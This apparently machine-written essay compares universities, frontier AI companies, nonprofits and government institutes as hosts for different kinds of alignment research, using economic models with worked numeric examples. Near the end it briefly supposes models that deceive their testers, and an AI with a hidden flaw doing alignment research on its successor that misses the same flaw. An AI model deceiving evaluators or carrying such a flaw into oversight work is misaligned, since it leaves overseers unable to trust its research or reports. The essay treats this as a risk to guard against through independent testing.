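| Britain's AI Security Institute | The government; for grants, also donors and companies | The institute; grantees propose their own projects | Priority access, if companies agree | Companies, for their confidential information | Until ministers change their minds |

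Researchers rarely get both access to the internals of a private frontier model and freedom to publish, because the company sets the terms of access. Those who can publish whatever they like mostly work on open models.

The hosts whose funding lasted longest had protected income, which came from a monopoly at Bell Labs and from patents in drug research. A tenured professor's salary can last just as long, but it supports only one person.

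Hosts also reward researchers for different things. In *Bridging Boundaries*, Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) describe these differences from their own experience in online trust and safety, a neighbouring field. Academics advance by publishing, company researchers by meeting business targets, and government researchers by producing evidence that officials can use. Nonprofit researchers need press coverage and grants. If alignment is similar, moving a project to another host will change what its researchers try to produce, even if the people and the question stay the same.

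### Freedom or direction

Nelson and Arrow explained why companies pay for too little basic research, but a government could respond by paying companies to do more. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, give a reason to use universities that doesn't depend on spillovers. They argue that scientists like to choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so.

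In their model, an idea has to pass through several stages and is worth nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage, a scientist can either do the work that moves the idea forward or follow something else. A free scientist prefers the useful work with probability α. A manager can insist on it, but nobody knows in advance which work the scientist will prefer. The scientist therefore wants extra pay for the risk of having to do the less attractive work. If a free scientist earns *R*, and having to do the less attractive work feels like losing *z*, a directed scientist earns

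*R* + (1 − α)*z*.

Let *p* be the chance that useful work succeeds, and let Π be the value of reaching the next stage. At the last stage, Π is the value of the finished product. With one scientist, a stage is worth

*p*Π − *R* − (1 − α)*z* under direction, and

α*p*Π − *R* under freedom.

Direction is better when *p*Π is greater than *z*. Near the end of the research, success is worth so much that keeping everyone on the task is worthwhile. At the beginning, so much can still go wrong that success in one stage is worth little, and low wages matter more.

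Suppose an idea has three stages, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and the finished product is worth 100. A free scientist earns 0.5 and is on target half the time. A scientist would give up 5 to avoid the less attractive work, so the directed wage is 3. The calculation works backward from the last stage, using the better result at each stage as the value of reaching it.

| Stage | Value of success | Worth under direction | Worth under freedom |
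|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 100 | 0.3 × 100 − 3 = 27 | 0.15 × 100 − 0.5 = 14.5 |
| Second | 27 | 0.3 × 27 − 3 = 5.1 | 0.15 × 27 − 0.5 = 3.55 |
| First | 5.1 | 0.3 × 5.1 − 3 = −1.47 | 0.15 × 5.1 − 0.5 = 0.265 |

Directing researchers works better in the last two stages, but the first stage is worth starting only if researchers are free to choose their own work. A company that had to do all three stages would expect to lose 1.47, and a university would expect to lose about 0.25. The idea is worth pursuing only if a university starts it and a company finishes it.

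Aghion and colleagues prove that a stage in which managers direct the research should never come before one in which scientists choose their own projects, even if the chance of success varies between stages. They also explain why a company can't just promise its scientists that freedom. Once it has hired them, its managers gain by steering their work, and the gain grows as the product gets closer. University administrators don't share in any profits, so they have less reason to interfere. OpenAI's broken promise to its Superalignment team shows how weak a company's promise to its researchers can be, although it was about computing power rather than choice of project.

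### Do scientists accept less pay for freedom?

The evidence for the wage assumption comes mainly from Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral job and looking for a permanent one. He compared different offers to the same person because the best scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom, which would hide any trade-off.

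Stern measured whether each employer let researchers publish, encouraged them to, and let them continue their own projects. Williams (2015) reports in *Scientific workforce* that jobs with more of these features paid about 20 percent less. The pattern was similar when Stern left out academic jobs. But the sample was only 164 offers to 66 biologists. The comparison is also reliable only if every offer was equally serious and the freer jobs didn't differ in other ways that affected pay.

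Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists what pay they would want from companies with different publication rules. The answers varied widely, and some seemed to regard publishing as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give up publishing. A company that keeps its alignment research secret could therefore hire people who don't mind, but might miss some of the best. The jobs were hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence than responses to real offers would be.

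Stern's figure supports the assumption that free scientists earn less than directed ones, but not the sixfold gap used in the example. If free scientists earn 20 percent less, then in the model the early stages belong in a university only if its scientists choose the useful work more than 80 percent of the time. Otherwise the university pays more than a company for each useful attempt.

Aghion and colleagues anticipated this problem, pointing out that scientists who would never take a company job don't appear in such comparisons, and that companies also have to pay the managers who direct the research. AI companies pay far more than most universities, but much of that gap probably reflects competition for talent. The model is therefore a good argument for the order in which hosts should take on a project, but it doesn't reliably show how long universities should keep one.

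### When scientists wander usefully

Freedom is worth more if a scientist who wanders off sometimes opens a new line of research. If these detours are worth *D* on average, direction is better only when *p*Π is greater than *z* + *D*. In the example, freedom would also be better in the second stage if *D* were above 3.1. That is a high threshold, because a new line too early for any company to want would be worth less than 1, so the average detour would have to open several.

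A study of research using laboratory mice gives some support to the idea that openness leads to more varied research. In the late 1990s, National Institutes of Health agreements made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016) found that more new researchers then entered the field and explored more varied directions. Scientists didn't create fewer new kinds of mice as a result.

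The mouse study is about access, since the researchers it examined were academics before and after the change. It suggests that letting more outsiders study capable AI models could broaden alignment research without moving researchers to new institutions.

### Why variety can be worth more than the market provides

*A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) examines whether companies will choose a good mix of their own research and startups' inventions. In the model, which leaves out spillovers, a large company first does its own research. If that fails, it can help one of two startups working on a different problem.

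The company chooses its chance of success, *p*, which costs ½*cp*². If its own invention would be worth *V*, it picks

*p* = (*V* − *F*)/*c*,

where *F* is what it expects to earn from the startup if its own research fails. The best choice for society replaces *F* with *S*, the value that the company's help adds for everyone. The two differ because a company can profit by taking customers from a rival with a similar product, which adds nothing for society. It also has to share its earnings with the startup, which works in the other direction.

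Suppose *V* is 100 and *c* is 200. Each startup has a 50 percent chance of inventing something for a market worth 100, and the company's help raises its partner's chance to 70 percent. If both startups succeed, the partners win 75 percent of the market. The company keeps 30 percent of the partners' income, so *F* is about 18.4. But its help benefits society only if the other startup fails, so *S* is 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 10. The company aims for a 41 percent chance of success in its own research, although 45 percent would be better.

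If each startup had only a 10 percent chance of succeeding alone and the company's help still added 20 points, *F* would be about 8.8 and *S* would be 18. The company would then aim for 46 percent when 41 percent would be better. So a large company can end up doing too little of its own research when startups are strong and too much when they are weak.

The result depends on large companies and startups solving different problems. This seems roughly true in alignment, where only the companies can study their own training runs. Few outside groups can yet give a frontier company a finished method. This resembles the case where startups are weak, so companies probably rely too little on outsiders now. If startups such as Goodfire become much better, companies may rely on them too much and cut their own teams.

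Variety also helps if several groups work on the same problem. When two groups each have a 50 percent chance of solving it, at least one will succeed 75 percent of the time if their chances are independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Groups that depend on one funder's judgment are probably in between, which is a reason to want more than one large donor.

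### Theory: universities, then nonprofits

Theoretical alignment research is early-stage, long-term work that suits universities, because it needs little access to private models and a tenured professor can pursue it for a decade. Chesterman and Loy think universities should take on work that is too speculative or too long-term to appeal to shareholders. Companies publish little theory. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classifies only two of the 80 company papers it reviews as work on designing systems to be safe from the start, a category that includes formal proofs.

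A nonprofit is a good second choice, especially one with an endowment. It can hire theorists no university department would employ, but it should publish more than MIRI did so that outsiders can find its mistakes.

The main worry about universities is that professors will drift towards elegant problems that have little to do with alignment. One person Bo and colleagues interviewed said the AI safety community tends to think much of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia, but thought this view was probably partly prejudice.

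Small incentives could reduce the drift. Suppose that in the earlier example, having to do the less attractive work is as bad for a scientist as losing 0.4 in pay half the time and 9.6 the other half, which still averages 5. A bonus of 0.4 for useful work would persuade those who mind only slightly. Scientists would then do useful work 75 percent of the time instead of 50, and their average pay would have to rise only from 0.5 to 0.6. The university would become a slightly better host for the second stage too, and the first stage would be worth 0.63 instead of 0.265. Grants for broad alignment questions, like those from Britain's Alignment Project, may work in much the same way.

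### Training methods: frontier companies, then nonprofits

A frontier company can trace a fault to its training data, try a correction and use it in the next model, and it has a commercial reason to do so. Delaney and colleagues found that 31 of the 80 company papers were about improving human feedback, the family of methods that includes RLHF. This is late-stage work, where directing researchers' work has the greatest advantage.

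A frontier AI company will put most effort into failures its customers notice, and it may keep the best methods to itself. A nonprofit with enough money for engineers and computing power could work on the neglected failures using open models. A university could do some of this work, but would find it harder to keep engineers. Neither could be sure a method would work on a private frontier model until the company tried it.

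### Interpretability: universities, then frontier companies

Interpretability is the hardest kind of research to match to a host. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it suits universities well because researchers can improve the techniques without the largest models and can publish their results as papers. One finding may also lead in many directions, including some that no company would follow. Open models let many groups explore different directions at once, as cheaper mice did in biology.

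Critics can reasonably reply that the methods most need to be tested on the most capable systems, whose internals universities usually can't inspect. Frontier companies are therefore a necessary second host, and arguably the first for checking a particular private model. They already do a lot of this research, having produced 19 of the 80 papers. Startups and government-funded labs could maintain the software that students leave behind, but startups have less reason to pursue general findings they can't sell.

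### Independent testing: nonprofits, then government institutes

A tester must be able to publish unfavourable findings, and Strauss and colleagues argue that companies may have commercial reasons not to look for them or publicise them. A startup that sells to the developers it tests has a milder conflict of interest. A nonprofit like METR, which has no investors and takes no money from AI companies, is therefore the best available host. A government institute can offer steadier funding and may get better access, but a minister who wants investment from AI companies might prefer that unfavourable findings get little attention.

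Neither host can make a company grant access. *Let's have more partial insiders* recommends that more people have some of an employee's access without becoming employees, partly so that they can criticise the company openly. It suggests that people overestimate how often they would lose access for open criticism. METR's experience with Anthropic supports this, but access can still shrink, as it did when OpenAI narrowed Apollo's project. A legal right to see internal models would help a nonprofit more than another donor would.

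### When alignment work also improves products

In the model of stages, a safety method that also makes an AI system more useful raises the value of the finished product, so companies should take over the research earlier and donors have less reason to fund it.

Companies may take over research from universities too soon. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, an idea has to pass through eight stages. Several scientists can try each stage, and each one who does useful work has a 10 percent chance of success. The best plan keeps the first three stages in universities, and the idea then has a 7.8 percent chance of passing all eight. If a company takes over as soon as it can make any profit, universities do only the first stage and the chance falls to 4.4 percent, because the company has to pay more for each scientist and so hires too few. The example exaggerates the difference by assuming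 that academic scientists cost nothing.

Interpretability seems most exposed to this, now that investors are investing so much in it. Funders could keep paying for general research at universities even after startups begin to sell interpretability tools.

The overlap with products also makes promises about safety research harder to enforce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the simulations, a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. A government that required companies to fund alignment research would therefore need to check what the money produced as well as how much they spent.

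### If there is very little time

Some researchers expect AI to surpass human experts within a few years. In Gan's main scenario, based on one by the AI Futures Project, AI that can automate coding arrives 18 months before AI that beats top experts. A new doctoral student would need about five years to finish, and an X-Lab would spend most of its first year planning.

Short timelines favour hosts that already have staff, computing power and access, which means frontier companies for training methods and existing testers for independent testing. Gan also finds that a company should do much of its safety research early, because early findings protect it for longer. In one version of his scenario, a company diverts extra computing power from its customers to safety research and uses much of it early. Its chance of catastrophe is 51 percent, compared with 75 percent for a company that devotes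 only 5 percent of its computing power to safety research throughout. The difference reflects both the extra computing power and the early start. Gan assumed the 75 percent, so neither number is a forecast.

Theory loses the most value when time is short, but it can still be worth funding. In the three-stage example, let *t* be the chance that there will be enough time to finish. The first stage is then worth 0.765*t* − 0.5, so it is worth starting only if *t* is above 65 percent. If the finished product were worth 200 instead of 100, a 24 percent chance would be enough. Someone who thinks a solution to alignment would be extremely valuable may therefore want to fund some theory even if they expect very little time. But it would make sense to pay people who can start now, such as professors who already work on related problems, before funding new doctoral programmes.

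### When AI systems do the research

Automation weakens the wage argument for universities. An AI system needs no extra pay to work on a project someone else chose, so *z* is zero. If running the system costs 0.5 per stage, the same as a free scientist, directed research is the better choice at all three stages of the example, and the first stage is worth about 2. The detours would no longer favour universities either, because a company could explore them just as cheaply. The remaining arguments for universities are the older ones about spillovers and open publication, and the need for someone independent to check the results.

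If AI systems did most of the research, access to computing power would also become more important than salaries. Gan assumes that a company starts by giving 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. Those shares would then largely determine how much capability and safety research the company did. A university that couldn't afford enough AI would fall behind even in theoretical research.

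*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most areas of capability research ten times faster before it does the same for safety research, because capability researchers get clearer feedback and depend more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast took about a week and is presented as uncertain, but the reasoning is plausible. An automated system can easily measure whether a new training method improves a test score, while nobody has an equally good measure of whether a model would deceive its testers.

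It recommends that companies give safety researchers better access to their AI tools than other researchers get. Extending this access to outsiders would let universities keep working on theory and interpretability, but they would then depend on the companies' tools as well as their models. A company's AI might also do much of the alignment research on its own successor. If that AI had a hidden flaw, it could produce research that missed the same flaw in the next model. Outside testers would need to examine the research as well as the finished model, ideally with AI from a different developer.
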